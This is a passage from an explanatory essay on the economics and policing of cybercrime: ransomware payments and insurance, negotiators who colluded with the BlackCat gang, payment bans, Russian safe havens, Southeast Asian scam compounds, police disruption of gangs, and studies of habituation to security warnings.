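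A forensic firm investigates how the attackers got in, what they copied and whether the backups still work. It may find a published decryption key for that type of ransomware. Meanwhile, a negotiator contacts the attackers, stalls and tries to lower the ransom. A few firms handle most insured cases, so they know which gangs supply working keys. In the survey behind Sophos' *State of Ransomware Report 2026* (2026), 51% of organizations that paid a ransom paid less than the attackers demanded.

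Before a victim pays a ransom, someone has to check whether the gang is under sanctions, because paying a sanctioned group can break American or British law. Payment firms compare the gang's behavior and cryptocurrency addresses with those of known groups, but they can't always identify the attackers. An executive at a reinsurer, a company that insures insurers, told MacColl and colleagues that in those cases people tended to assume the attackers weren't under sanctions.

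The company then asks its insurer for written consent, which many policies require, and a specialist firm buys and sends the cryptocurrency. The company usually pays the ransom itself and claims it back, less the deductible. Some policies also cover the investigators' fees and the revenue lost while systems were down.

Each step has a sensible purpose, and together they let a company that has never owned cryptocurrency pay a criminal abroad within days. The steps can also make it easier to refuse. A director at a ransomware recovery firm told MacColl and colleagues that victims became less likely to pay if they could delay the decision by even a few days. Insurance that covers lost revenue gives victims some of that time.

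### Lake City

Lake City, a town of about 13,000 people in northern Florida, was hit by ransomware in June 2019. On June 10, officials noticed that they couldn't make calls or send email, and the IT staff found encrypted files on the city's servers. The attackers wanted 86 bitcoin, then about $700,000. The city's insurer, Beazley, brought in a negotiation firm called Coveware, which got the price down to 42 bitcoin, ProPublica reported. Bitcoin's price had risen in the meantime, so the 51% discount in bitcoin was only about 34% in dollars, and the ransom came to about $460,000.

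The city owed a $10,000 deductible, and its insurance covered the rest. The city manager called paying the cheapest option, according to Insurance Journal (2019), and the council approved the payment unanimously without asking questions. A week earlier, Riviera Beach, also in Florida, had agreed to pay $600,000.

Lake City's IT staff had been restoring deleted backups with some success. A city spokesman thought they might have recovered most of the files without paying the ransom, but at about three times the cost. If he meant three times the ransom, recovery would have cost about $1.4 million, and the city's insurance policy covered only $1 million. The city would then have paid about $380,000 instead of $10,000, and the insurer about $1 million instead of $450,000. On those figures, paying the ransom saved both of them money, while any harm from encouraging further attacks fell mostly on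 other people.

These savings depend on the attackers' key restoring the files. Weeks after the payment, the city still hadn't recovered all its files, according to Pulse Uganda's *They Paid Nearly a Half Million in Ransom. Where's the Data?*, and its staff thought they might have to scan thousands of pages of old records again.

Cities that refused to pay often spent far more than the ransom. Baltimore, which had no cyber insurance, refused a $76,000 demand in 2019 and had spent over $5.3 million on recovery by August. Atlanta refused a $51,000 demand in 2018 and spent about $8.5 million. Paying saves somewhat less than these figures suggest, because a city that pays still has to clean and secure its systems.

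### Whether insurance feeds extortion

ProPublica used Lake City to argue that insurers were helping ransomware grow. Cyber insurance was very profitable at the time. In 2018 insurers paid out about 35 cents in claims per dollar of US cyber premiums, compared with about 62 cents for property and casualty insurance as a whole. News of each attack also frightened more organizations into buying a policy. One consultant described two clients with backup systems whose insurers offered to cover six-figure ransoms rather than spend several days finding out whether the backups worked. Fabian Wosar of the security company Emsisoft said insurers would pay any ransom that was cheaper than the lost revenue they would otherwise have to cover.

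The Conti gang told its members to search victims' files for words such as "insurance" and "underwriting", according to a training manual that leaked in 2021. MacColl and colleagues found good evidence that gangs sometimes use stolen policies in negotiations, but little evidence that they pick victims for being insured. Gangs mostly break in wherever they find a weakness. Criminals who sell access to hacked networks typically advertise the victim's country, industry and revenue, but seldom its insurance.

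The study, based on interviews with 65 experts in 2021 and 2022, found no compelling evidence that insured victims were much more likely to pay. Almost all the interviewees said insurers don't advise victims for or against paying. Lake City's spokesman had told ProPublica that the insurer made the decision for the city, but someone directly involved in the case said he was mistaken. This person said the advice came from a lawyer, and that so many people were on the call that city officials couldn't tell who was who.

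This correction matters less than it seems, because insurers usually choose the lawyers and other firms on their lists. The interviews are also weak evidence on whether insurance leads to more payments. Thirty of the 65 interviewees worked in insurance and another ten for incident response or negotiation firms, and the study didn't compare how often insured and uninsured victims paid. One broker had never seen an insurer object once a client decided to pay. A recovery firm's director admitted that, a few years earlier, companies had definitely been paying when it wasn't a last resort. So ProPublica may have been right about 2019 even if the interviewees were right about 2022.

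*How Cyber Insurance Influences the Ransomware Payment Decision* (Cartwright, Cartwright and MacColl, 2023) presents an economic model in which insurance can make payment more or less likely, depending on how badly the attack disrupts the business and whether the attackers stole sensitive data. The terms of the policy can matter just as much. Suppose the ransom is $500,000 and recovering without paying it would cost $800,000. An uninsured company saves $300,000 by paying. If a policy covers either choice in full, paying saves the company nothing, so it can refuse on principle without losing money. But if the policy covers the whole ransom and only $200,000 of recovery costs, refusing would cost the company $600,000 and paying would cost it nothing, so paying saves it twice as much as it would without insurance.

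Insurers can more plausibly claim to have improved security, although they did so only after losing money. They had competed so fiercely that, one underwriter recalled, a company could answer no to every security question on the application and still get a policy. Ransomware claims among clients of the broker Aon then rose 323% between early 2019 and late 2021, and many of the largest American cyber insurers lost money. Insurers responded by raising prices, limiting cover and demanding better security. MacColl and colleagues couldn't yet tell whether the new requirements had reduced attacks. The requirements also applied to few British businesses, only 7% of which had a dedicated cyber policy in 2023.

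### What one payment does to the next victim

Laszka, Farhang and Grossklags developed an early game-theoretic model of ransomware in "On the Economics of Ransomware" (2017). In the model, organizations decide how much to invest in backups and whether to pay ransoms, and attackers respond to what they expect to earn. Backups protect the organization that has them, and if enough organizations have them, they can also deter attacks on everyone. A single organization has little reason to consider that second benefit.

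Paying a ransom can save a company money while funding attacks on others. Suppose an attack costs a gang $30,000 and the ransom is $300,000. The gang breaks even if one victim in ten pays. A company that would otherwise spend $500,000 on recovery saves $200,000 by paying, but its ransom covers ten more attacks. If each of those attacks costs its victim $400,000, the company has financed $4 million of damage to others.

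This is close to a worst case, because gangs don't reinvest everything and would have carried out some of the attacks anyway. Ransoms probably have a larger effect by raising expectations of profit, since news of them attracts new gangs whether or not the old ones reinvest. Victims as a group would be better off if nobody paid, but each one still saves money by paying. Insurers could in principle coordinate their customers, as RUSI's *Insurance as Crime Governance* describes kidnap insurers doing, but MacColl and colleagues found no strong evidence that cyber insurers had done so across the market.

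### Negotiators who worked for the gang

A negotiator knows how much the victim is prepared to pay, which is what the attackers most want to find out. Angelo Martino worked for the American incident response company DigitalMint, according to ITPro's *Working with the enemy*. In April 2023 he began selling his clients' negotiating positions and insurance details to BlackCat, the gang that was extorting them. If a company with $1 million of cover says it can't raise more than $200,000, a gang that knows the policy limit has no reason to believe it.

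Martino betrayed five clients in this way, according to the Department of Justice's *Florida Ransomware Negotiator Who Extorted and Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Sentenced*. He also carried out attacks with Kevin Martin, who joined the same company, and Ryan Goldberg, who worked for another incident response firm. They paid BlackCat 20% of any ransom to use its software. The three men attacked five companies and extorted money from one, according to CyberScoop's *Former incident responders sentenced to 4 years in prison*. That ransom was worth about $1.2 million, which left each man about $320,000 after BlackCat's share and before the cost of laundering it.

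After the FBI tracked Goldberg through ten countries, he and Martin pleaded guilty in December 2025 and were each sentenced to four years the following spring, according to the Department of Justice's *Two Americans Who Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Using ALPHV BlackCat Ransomware Sentenced*. Martino was sentenced to 70 months in July 2026. Investigators seized $10 million of his assets, including a food truck and a luxury fishing boat. Holt (2026) reports in *A ransomware negotiator who colluded with attackers to scam victims was sentenced* that officials said he had helped take more than $75 million from victims.

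Some legal fee arrangements in the trade also create bad incentives, though three criminals don't prove that all of it is corrupt. MacColl and colleagues heard of at least one firm that took a percentage of every ransom it paid, so it earned less when it negotiated a lower price. ProPublica had found two data recovery firms that claimed to unlock files with their own technology but often just paid the attackers.

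### Fewer victims pay, but ransomware still does

Payment has become less common in Coveware's figures, even with so much professional help available. The share of its clients that paid fell from 76% in 2019 to 41% in 2022, according to MacColl and colleagues. In the third quarter of 2026, nearly 80% of incidents ended without a payment, according to Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026).

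One reason is that many attackers now steal data without encrypting anything. At the insurer Resilience, 65% of extortion claims in the second half of 2025 involved no encryption, up from 49% in the first half, according to Muncaster's *Extortion-Only Attacks Increase, With Data Theft Dominating Ransomware* (2026). A victim can test a decryption key but can't check whether a criminal has deleted every copy of stolen data. In the second quarter of 2026, only 15% of Coveware's clients in pure data-theft cases paid, a low point at the time, according to the company's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026).

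Resilience's data suggest that most victims who refuse to pay are making a good decision. Resilience estimated that 30–40% of stolen data eventually leaks when the victim pays, and 40–50% when it refuses. If paying lowers the chance of a leak by ten percentage points, companies paying Coveware's latest median of $400,000 would spend $4 million for every leak they prevented. A company that pays may still have to notify the people affected. In 2026, leaked chats from a gang called the Silent Ransom Group identified several victims that had paid to keep their incidents secret.

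Victims have become much less willing to pay over stolen data, as campaigns by a gang called CL0P show. CL0P exploits flaws in widely used business software to steal from many organizations at once. Coveware estimated in *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) that close to 25% of victims paid in the first such campaign, in 2021, close to 20% in one in early 2023, and about 2.5% in another a few months later. It recorded no payments in the 2024 campaign. But the campaign with the 2.5% rate reached 2,000 to 3,000 organizations, so 50 to 75 may have paid, probably more than in 2021. A gang can make up for a much lower payment rate by attacking more victims.

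Other sources give higher payment rates than Coveware does. The blockchain analysis company Chainalysis put the rate for 2025 at 28%, according to The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*. In Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, 69% of ransomware victims refused to pay, according to Elastio's *The 2026 DBIR Makes Recovery Your Ransomware Plan*. But a survey by the security company Proofpoint found that 54% of victims worldwide paid, according to SC Media's *Ransomware payments fail to prevent repeat attacks, new data shows* (2026), and Sophos' *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) reported 48%. Much of the disagreement comes from whom each source counts:

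| Data | Victims included | Share that paid |
|---|---|---|
| Coveware, third quarter of 2026 | Its own cases | Just over 20% |
| Chainalysis, 2025 | Payments traced on blockchains, compared with attacks that gangs claimed | 28% |
| Verizon, 2026 report | Ransomware victims in the breaches it analyzed | 31% |
| Sophos, 2026 survey | Organizations whose data attackers had encrypted | 48% |
| Proofpoint, 2026 survey | Organizations that reported extortion | 54% |

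Encryption accounts for a large part of the gap. Suppose attackers encrypt the data of 35 victims in every 100, as in Resilience's claims, and 48% of those victims pay, as in Sophos' survey. If 15% of the other 65 pay, as in Coveware's data-theft cases, the overall rate is

0.35 × 48% + 0.65 × 15% = 26.6%

This calculation is only a rough check because it mixes three sources, but the result is close to the Chainalysis and Verizon figures. It also suggests that victims with locked files may not have changed their behavior much recently. The payment rate reported by Sophos has averaged roughly 50% over four years, so some of the recent fall in other sources' rates probably comes from the shift toward data theft.

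Each source also has its own bias. Coveware sees only victims that hire a negotiation firm, and it now belongs to Veeam, which sells backup software that can reduce the need to pay. Proofpoint's survey depends on which organizations answered and what they counted as extortion. A company that quickly restored its files may not have considered itself a victim.

Chainalysis' payment rate seems to divide the number of payments by a separate count of the attacks gangs claim. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* gives the earlier rates as 78.9% for 2022, 72.2% for 2023 and 63.8% for 2024. A fall from 63.8% to 28% in one year would be a very large change in behavior, and part of it could come from the way gangs report attacks. Suppose 100 companies are attacked and 40 quietly pay. If the gangs name 50 of the others on their websites, the rate is 40 payments for 50 claimed attacks, or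 80%. If the gangs then add 50 old or invented victims to their lists, the rate drops to 40%, although the same number of companies paid. Claimed attacks rose by 50% in 2025, and some of that increase may be padding.

Estimates of the typical ransom differ even more than the payment rates. The median payment was nearly $60,000 in Chainalysis' data for 2025 and $139,875 in Verizon's report, according to Insurance Journal (2026). It was $769,000 in the Sophos survey, which leaves out the smallest businesses.

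Total payments better indicate whether ransomware is still profitable, and they have barely changed. When Chainalysis published its report, it had traced about $820 million in payments for 2025 and expected the total to reach about $900 million as it identified more. Its 2024 total had similarly grown from $813 million to $892 million. Fewer victims paid, but larger payments made up the difference. Gangs can make good money when only 20% of victims pay, the rate Martino and his partners achieved.

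### Sanctions, bans and reporting duties

Each victim gains by paying a ransom, but victims as a group lose. A law against paying could solve this problem. Italy took a similar approach to kidnapping by freezing the assets of victims' families so that they couldn't pay. Governments have mostly been more cautious about ransomware.

The United States has no general ban on ransom payments. In October 2020 the Treasury warned that anyone who paid a sanctioned gang, or helped a victim pay one, could face penalties even without knowing who the gang was. An updated advisory in September 2021, a few months after the attack on Colonial Pipeline, offered more lenient treatment to victims that had good security and reported quickly to the police. MacColl and colleagues thought that insured victims were more aware of these risks, partly because insurers can't reimburse a payment to a sanctioned group.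 But gangs have learned to change their names, which makes it harder to tell whether they are sanctioned.

Two states have gone further by banning ransom payments by their own public bodies. In 2021, North Carolina prohibited state agencies and local governments from paying ransoms or communicating with the attackers about them. In July 2022, Florida barred state agencies, counties and municipalities from paying and required them to report an attack within 12 hours. The Florida law would have prevented Lake City's council from approving its 2019 ransom payment.

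Payment bans in two states probably don't deter many attacks. Gangs tend to break into a network before they learn whose it is, and a gang already inside a Florida county's network has already put in most of the effort and can still try to sell the data. A ban can also force a victim to spend millions on recovery instead of a few hundred thousand dollars on a ransom, so a state that forbids payment has a strong reason to help with the recovery. In Sophos' 2026 survey, 72% of local and state government organizations paid, more than in any other sector. The survey covers several countries, so it doesn't measure the effect of the two bans, but it suggests how much pressure public bodies are under to pay.

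A ban on every organization in a large country would be much harder for gangs to overlook, and might cut their income enough to make some of them quit. It would also be harsher on victims. A hospital might have to choose between breaking the law and canceling operations, and if a company paid in secret, the gang could also threaten to reveal the payment.

France has instead required businesses, since April 2023, to file a complaint with the authorities within 72 hours of discovering a cyberattack if they want to collect on their insurance for it. They may still pay the ransom. The rule gives insured companies a strong reason to report, but gives none to uninsured ones, which are also less likely to have a lawyer to advise them.

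Since May 30, 2025, Australia has required businesses with an annual turnover of more than A$3 million, and those responsible for critical infrastructure, to report a ransom payment within 72 hours of making it, whether or not they have insurance. This should eventually produce better figures than surveys or negotiators' client lists. But a report made after the payment can't help the victim avoid paying, so the requirement will reduce ransomware only if the police can use the information against the gangs.

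In July 2025 the British government said it intended to ban ransom payments by public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure, and to make other organizations notify the authorities before paying. MacColl and colleagues had argued against a general ban two years earlier. They wanted insurers to require written evidence that a victim had exhausted its other options, and to make the victim notify the authorities before paying.

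Notifying officials before paying has an advantage over Australia's rule, because officials sometimes have a better solution than the negotiator. In December 2023 the FBI disrupted BlackCat and offered hundreds of its victims a tool to unlock their files, which saved them about $99 million in ransoms, according to the Department of Justice. A victim that had already paid would have learned of the tool too late to avoid the ransom.

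## Safe havens: cybercriminals whom foreign police cannot reach

Even when victims report a ransom payment, the police may be able to identify the gang but not arrest its members. Many of the best-known ransomware gangs operate from Russia, whose constitution forbids extraditing Russian citizens. A country is a safe haven if its authorities leave cybercriminals alone as long as the victims are abroad.

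### The bargain attributed to Russia

According to the usual account, Russian police seldom prosecute hackers who attack only foreigners, and in return the hackers occasionally work for the intelligence services. Nobody has produced a written agreement, and there probably isn't one. *Dark Covenant 3.0*, a report by the security company Recorded Future, describes links ranging from direct contact to a tacit understanding in which officials do nothing.

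The criminals' own software is the easiest evidence to verify. DarkSide, a ransomware program from 2020 and 2021, checked a computer's language settings and shut itself down if it found Russian or one of several other languages of the former Soviet Union. Gangs also commonly forbid their affiliates, the freelance hackers who use their software for a share of the ransom, to attack former Soviet countries. Since May 2024, Recorded Future has seen them rule out the BRICS countries too, a group that includes China, India and Brazil. These rules show where criminals expect trouble, but they would make sense even without a bargain with the authorities, because Russian police have more reason to act when a Russian company complains to them.

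American prosecutors have better evidence that hackers worked for the state. In 2017 they charged two officers of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, with directing a theft of data from at least 500 million Yahoo accounts. The officers allegedly used Alexsey Belan, a hacker already wanted by the United States, instead of arresting him. Prosecutors said he also searched the accounts for gift cards and credit card numbers for his own profit. The Russians never stood trial, but another hacker in the case, Karim Baratov, pleaded guilty after Canadian police arrested him. In 2019 the US Treasury said that the leader of the gang Evil Corp had also worked for the FSB.

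Leaked chats are less reliable evidence. Soon after the Conti gang declared its support for Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, someone published its internal messages. One member, known as Professor, discussed contacts in Russia's foreign intelligence service who wanted information about COVID-19. Recorded Future thinks he was either an informant or paying bribes to avoid arrest. Conti also supposedly targeted members of Bellingcat, a group of investigative journalists, for the FSB. Recorded Future calls some of this evidence anecdotal, and gang members had reasons to exaggerate their connections when talking to each other.

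Russia's arrests also suggest that it protects some cybercriminals and not others. In September 2024, American and European authorities seized the infrastructure of three money-laundering services run by a Russian, Sergei Ivanov. About a week later, Russian investigators announced that they had arrested nearly 100 people and seized $16 million. But when European authorities put four men linked to Conti and its sister gang Trickbot on their most-wanted list, Recorded Future saw no Russian action against them. It concluded that Russia protects hackers who supply intelligence and sacrifices those who only handle money.

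Russia seldom punishes these hackers, and some of them have worked for the state, but it is still an inference that the Kremlin grants leniency in exchange for that work. Bribery or rivalry between Russian agencies could produce much the same pattern. The theory is also hard to test, because its supporters tend to count both arrests and the lack of them as evidence for it. For example, when Russia imprisoned a security officer for taking hackers' bribes, *Take the bribe but watch your back* (Messieh, 2024) interpreted the imprisonment as a way to maintain a protection racket, not as a crackdown.

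### Colonial Pipeline and the REvil arrests

Events in 2021 tested whether Russia could act against the gangs under pressure. In May, hackers using DarkSide ransomware attacked Colonial Pipeline, which supplies about 45% of the fuel used on the US East Coast. The company shut the pipeline for several days, gasoline ran short, and the federal government declared an emergency in 17 states.

Colonial Pipeline paid a ransom of 75 bitcoins, worth $4.4 million at the time, according to CyberScoop's *DOJ seizes $2.3 million in cryptocurrency payments from Colonial Pipeline ransomware attack* (2021). A month later the Justice Department seized 63.7 of them. Investigators had traced them to an address for which the FBI had the private key, which works like a password, according to JURIST's *DOJ announces recovery of millions paid in ransom to pipeline hackers* (2021). The government recovered 85%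 of the bitcoins but only about 52% of the ransom's original dollar value, because bitcoin's price had fallen.

Soon after the attack, the DarkSide gang announced that it was retiring, citing its own success and pressure from US law enforcement, according to Kramer Levin's *DOJ Seizes Millions in Ransom Paid to Colonial Pipeline Hackers*. But the FBI later linked many of its developers and money launderers to BlackCat, the gang that bought secrets from the negotiator Angelo Martino.

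President Biden met President Putin in Geneva that June and gave him a list of 16 kinds of critical infrastructure that hackers should leave alone. About two weeks later another gang, REvil, used the servers of the software company Kaseya to spread ransomware to companies around the world. Biden phoned Putin and urged him to act. In January 2022 Russian authorities raided addresses across the country and detained 14 REvil suspects. An American official said one of them was responsible for the Colonial attack.

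The raids suggest that Russian agencies could find these people when their government wanted them to. They are weaker evidence of its commitment to fighting cybercrime, because Russian troops were already massing near Ukraine and the invasion followed within six weeks. That April, a Russian security official said that Washington had closed the channel the two governments used to discuss cybercrime.

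Only eight of the 14 suspects came before a court, according to The Record's *Russia releases REvil members after convictions for payment card fraud* (2025). Four received sentences of 4.5 to 6 years in October 2024, SecurityWeek reported. The other four were sentenced to five years in June 2025 but released because the court decided they had already spent enough time in custody. Their convictions were for card fraud, mostly against Americans, and were unrelated to REvil's ransomware attacks.

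More than three years in detention is a far harsher punishment than most cybercriminals ever face, but it is mild by American standards. A US court sentenced Yaroslav Vasinskyi, a Ukrainian member of REvil caught at the Polish border, to almost 14 years in prison and ordered him to repay $16 million, according to Jones (2025).

Chainalysis estimates that worldwide ransom payments fell by roughly 40% in 2022 and then reached a record in 2023. The arrests may have contributed to the dip, but the war probably contributed more. It divided gangs with both Russian and Ukrainian members, and new sanctions made victims more nervous about whom they were paying.

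### Arrests outside Russia

Russian hackers lose most of this protection when they travel abroad. Between June and early September 2026, the United States extradited three Russian suspects from Cyprus, Georgia and Thailand, according to The Moscow Times' *U.S. Extradites 3 Russians Accused of Cybercrime Since June* (2026). Italian police arrested Aleksei Volkov of St. Petersburg in Rome, and an American court later sentenced him to 81 months in prison for helping ransomware gangs, the U.S. Department of Justice announced.

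These arrests are too rare and too slow to deter many people. Eckel's *An Alleged Russian FSB Hacker Traveled To Thailand* describes arrests of Russian hackers abroad as relatively rare these days. One of the three men extradited in 2026, Searzhudin Aktulayev, is accused of sending malicious files to about 80,000 users of a freelancing website in 2016 and 2017. If he did it, he remained free for about eight years before Cypriot police arrested him in May 2025.

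### Scam compounds in Southeast Asia

Scam companies have also found a haven in Southeast Asia. Ransomware gangs can work from apartments, but these companies have filled large walled compounds with workers, many of them trafficked and held by force. As many as 300,000 people work in scam centers in Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos, according to The Straits Times' *UN says human trafficking into Asian scam centres is surging* (2026). A UN report put scam losses in 2025 at between $88.3 billion and $114.1 billion, according to ABC News' *International criminal groups use technology to expand in, beyond Asia* (2026). Even the lower figure is more than four times what Americans reported losing to all online crime that year.

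Nobody could hide an operation of this size from the local police, so the owners seem to have bought protection. In October 2025 US prosecutors charged Chen Zhi, founder of the Cambodian conglomerate Prince Group, with running forced-labor compounds. They alleged that he and his executives bribed officials and used political influence in several countries to avoid the police, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chairman of Prince Group Indicted for Operating Cambodian Forced Labor Scam Compounds*. Landlords also profited. Reuters found that a company controlled by a powerful Cambodian tycoon leased out buildings beside one of its casinos at above-market rents, and that the compound there housed scam operations, as reported in AsiaOne's *Cambodian tycoon was landlord to Chinese scammers and human traffickers* (2026).

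Foreign governments have more targets when a haven depends on money and buildings. The United States sanctioned Prince Group and asked a court to let it keep 127,271 bitcoins, worth about $15 billion, that it said were linked to Chen's frauds. That is more than twice what Americans reported losing to cryptocurrency investment scams in 2025. Cambodia handed Chen over to China in January 2026, and in July China brought a new charge against him that could carry the death penalty (Zhang 2026, *China charges alleged scam kingpin Chen Zhi with intentional injury*).

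Cambodia began a national crackdown in July 2025, and in August 2026 its government declared that no scam compounds remained in the country. By the end of September 2026, the authorities had investigated 910 locations, charged and detained 5,778 people and sent 22,892 foreigners home, according to The Straits Times' *Anti-scam action sees US$1b in Cambodia’s Prince Group assets frozen* (2026).

Amnesty International disputes how much the police achieved. Its report *Cambodia* (2026) found evidence of state action at only 24 of the 86 compounds it had identified, and of mass releases or escapes at seven more. Survivors of one compound said that police came to drink coffee with the managers and remove bodies, but arrested nobody. The Cambodian government says it has since investigated all 86 "major" centers that the government had identified. The matching totals may be a coincidence, and Amnesty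 complained that the government had not published which sites it investigated.

*Cambodia's Scam Crackdown Has Failed to Stop the Industry's Global Spread* (Le, 2026) reported that many of the bosses had moved and set up in hotels and apartments in Cambodia and in countries as far away as Croatia and Nigeria. Sri Lankan police arrested more than 1,000 foreigners for suspected cybercrime in the first months of 2026. In October Vietnamese police charged 88 foreigners who had allegedly run romance scams from a rented hotel since June, using equipment from Cambodia. The group hired no Vietnamese staff and avoided Vietnamese victims, much as DarkSide avoided Russian computers. Police say it did this to escape detection, which suggests that criminals may spare locals without having any deal with the state.

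A new operation is also cheap to start. A Vietnamese investigator told Le that equipping a team of 15 would cost less than $4,000, because sellers on Telegram now offer scripts, stolen data and money laundering. The police estimate that the hotel group took nearly $2 million, or about $22,000 per person charged. At that rate, a team of 15 would bring in about $340,000 before wages and laundering fees.

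The crackdown has still made the business harder to run. A hotel can't hold thousands of prisoners, and small teams lose the economies of scale of a compound. Analysts told Le that more of the workers now seem to be volunteers, although the UN's migration agency reported a sharp rise in trafficking into scam centers in July 2026. It is too early to know whether the smaller operations steal less in total.

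### Whether havens make cybercrime permanent

Police also struggle with some cybercriminals at home, which suggests that safe havens may not be the main reason cybercrime persists. Many of the hackers known as Scattered Spider are young Americans and Britons who phone a company's help desk, pretend to be employees and talk the staff into resetting passwords. In 2023 they attacked the casino companies Caesars, which reportedly paid about $15 million, and MGM Resorts, which put its losses at around $100 million. Reuters reported that November that the FBI had known the identities of at least a dozen members for more than six months.

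Police did arrest some members. A Florida man, Noah Urban, was sentenced to ten years in prison in August 2025. The next month prosecutors charged a London teenager, Thalha Jubair, whom the United States accused of taking part in about 120 intrusions that brought in at least $115 million in ransoms. Prison will keep some of them offline for years, which no one has achieved with Conti's leaders. But by the time Jubair was charged, an overlapping group had claimed the attack on Jaguar Land Rover.

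Havens still matter in such cases because the people who break in often depend on suppliers who live in safe havens. Scattered Spider used BlackCat's ransomware in 2023, as did Martino and his partners. When police arrest one of BlackCat's customers in Florida, the gang can still find others.

The police can also attack a gang's computers and reputation from abroad. In February 2024 Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA), the FBI and other agencies took over the systems of LockBit, then the most active ransomware gang. They found stolen data that victims had paid LockBit to delete, and in May they identified its leader as a Russian named Dmitry Khoroshev. LockBit had a new website within a week of the takeover, but affiliates had good reason to avoid a gang whose records the police had read. The NCA reported that LockBit's active affiliates fell from 194 to 69 and that its monthly attacks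 in Britain fell by 73%.

Chainalysis counted about $900 million in ransoms in both 2024 and 2025, down from about $1.25 billion in 2023. The decline has lasted much longer than the four-month drop in spam after the McColo shutdown. LockBit's troubles can't explain all of it, since BlackCat also collapsed in March 2024 after cheating an affiliate, and more victims were refusing to pay.

Operation Endgame, which European and American police launched in May 2024, targeted the suppliers of ransomware gangs, including providers of the malware that gives gangs initial access to a network. Afterward, Recorded Future saw established gangs advertise less for affiliates and become more cautious about whom they admitted. Some gangs now demand a deposit, such as $5,000. Impostors also became more common. One group calling itself Babuk 2.0 listed 64 victims, at least 56 of which had already appeared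 on other gangs' websites. All this makes it harder for a new criminal to get started, which lowers the spread rate in the steady-state model. But at least 21 new affiliate programs opened between May 2024 and September 2025, more than one a month.

The most careful measurements come from the smaller trade in "booters", websites that, for a few tens of dollars a month, will flood a target with traffic to knock it offline. In "Booting the Booters" (2019), Collier, Thomas and colleagues used five years of attack records to estimate how attacks changed after each intervention. Seizing a single booter reduced attacks only briefly, and well-publicized court cases had no consistent effect. Broader action had longer-lasting effects. Attacks were lower for 13 weeks after a large hacking forum closed its booter market, and fell by a third for at least ten weeks after the FBI seized a group of sites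 and charged some of their operators in December 2018.

A later study by several of the same researchers, "Assessing the Aftermath" (2025), found less encouraging results from two waves of seizures that began in December 2022. Over half of the sites in the first wave came back, typically within a day, and the reduction in attacks lasted six weeks at most. The second wave had little measurable effect. The returning sites lost 80–90% of their visitors, so the seizures hurt particular businesses much more than the market as a whole.

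The booters probably recovered because almost anyone can open one and customers are easy to find, which is also true of small scam teams. A lack of jurisdiction doesn't explain the recovery, because police had already arrested operators in Britain, the United States and Israel. Ending the havens would therefore probably leave a good deal of cybercrime in place. It would matter most for ransomware, where a few experienced developers and managers can spend a whole career serving one group of affiliates after another. Police who cannot arrest these people have to keep disrupting their operations.

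### The UN cybercrime convention

A UN treaty might help close havens, but it could take years to come into force. The General Assembly adopted the Convention against Cybercrime in December 2024, after a process that Russia had started. More than 60 countries signed it when it opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025, but the United States did not. Countries can sign until December 31, 2026, and the convention takes effect 90 days after the fortieth ratification. The UN's convention against organized crime, which had the same threshold, took almost three years to take effect.

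Human rights groups and technology companies object mainly to the convention's reach. It would require governments to help each other collect electronic evidence of any "serious crime", meaning any offense with a maximum sentence of at least four years, even if it had nothing to do with hacking. In some countries that could include criticizing the government. A government can refuse a request it believes is politically motivated, but this does little to protect a dissident if the government receiving the request is equally repressive. Security researchers also worry that the convention's broad ban on unauthorized access could criminalize people who look for flaws in order to report them.

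The convention would do little about Russian ransomware gangs. It requires a country that won't extradite a suspect because he is its citizen to submit the case to its own prosecutors if asked. Russia could satisfy that rule with trials like those of the REvil members, since the convention doesn't guarantee a conviction or a long sentence. Hostile governments can make such a rule work when both want to, as the United States and Cuba did with hijackers in 1973. Russia has less to gain from a similar arrangement as long as the gangs leave Russian companies alone.

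## Breach notices, security warnings and the resignation of ordinary users

Police can't reach many cybercriminals, so ordinary people have to do more to protect themselves. Companies and officials send them security warnings, advice and letters about stolen data, and people ignore much of it. Habituation may have stopped them noticing warnings they have seen many times. They may be tired of security, or resigned to losing their data whatever they do. Or they may be right to ignore the advice because the burden of following it would outweigh the benefit.

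### Habituation in the laboratory and on the phone

Bonnie Anderson, Anthony Vance and colleagues have used brain scans to measure habituation to security warnings. In *From Warning to Wallpaper*, they scanned 25 people and found that activity in brain regions related to attention declined less with repeated viewing when a warning's appearance kept changing. A second experiment, which tracked the mouse movements of 80 people on their own computers, gave a similar result.

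Those experiments didn't show what happens over several days. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues therefore scanned 15 people once a day for five days in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018). Each person saw 40 warnings four times a day while an eye tracker counted fixations, the moments when the gaze rests on one spot. The average fell from 9.1 fixations per warning on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth.

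Attention to warnings recovered only partly overnight. Each repetition of a warning within a day reduced the number of eye fixations by about 0.25, so three repetitions reduced it by about 0.76. A night without warnings restored about 0.37, or roughly half of the loss. Brain activity showed a similar partial recovery.

People in a scanner have nothing to lose by ignoring a warning, so the researchers also ran a field experiment. They built an app store and asked 102 students to install and rank three apps from it every weekday for three weeks. Before each installation, a warning listed the app's permissions. The students had passed a quiz on four permissions they should always refuse, such as letting an app charge purchases to their credit card. They saw about five warnings a day, and more than a third included a forbidden permission.

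At first, the students refused 87% of the apps they were supposed to refuse. After three weeks, students whose warnings always looked the same refused only 55%, while those whose warnings kept changing refused 76%.

None of the apps was dangerous, so students in either group who broke the rule came to no harm and may have learned that they could ignore it. That can't explain the 21-point gap between the groups, so habituation probably accounts for at least 21 points of the decline among students whose warnings stayed the same. The other group's 11-point decline could come from habituation, boredom or the discovery that nothing bad happened.

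Habituated people can also miss a new warning. Vance and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people saw the same message many times in quick succession. When its contents changed, only 14% noticed immediately.

These results apply best to warnings that people see every day. Breach notices usually arrive weeks or months apart, which gives attention more time to recover. Habituation is therefore less likely to explain why people ignore them.

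### Security fatigue and digital resignation

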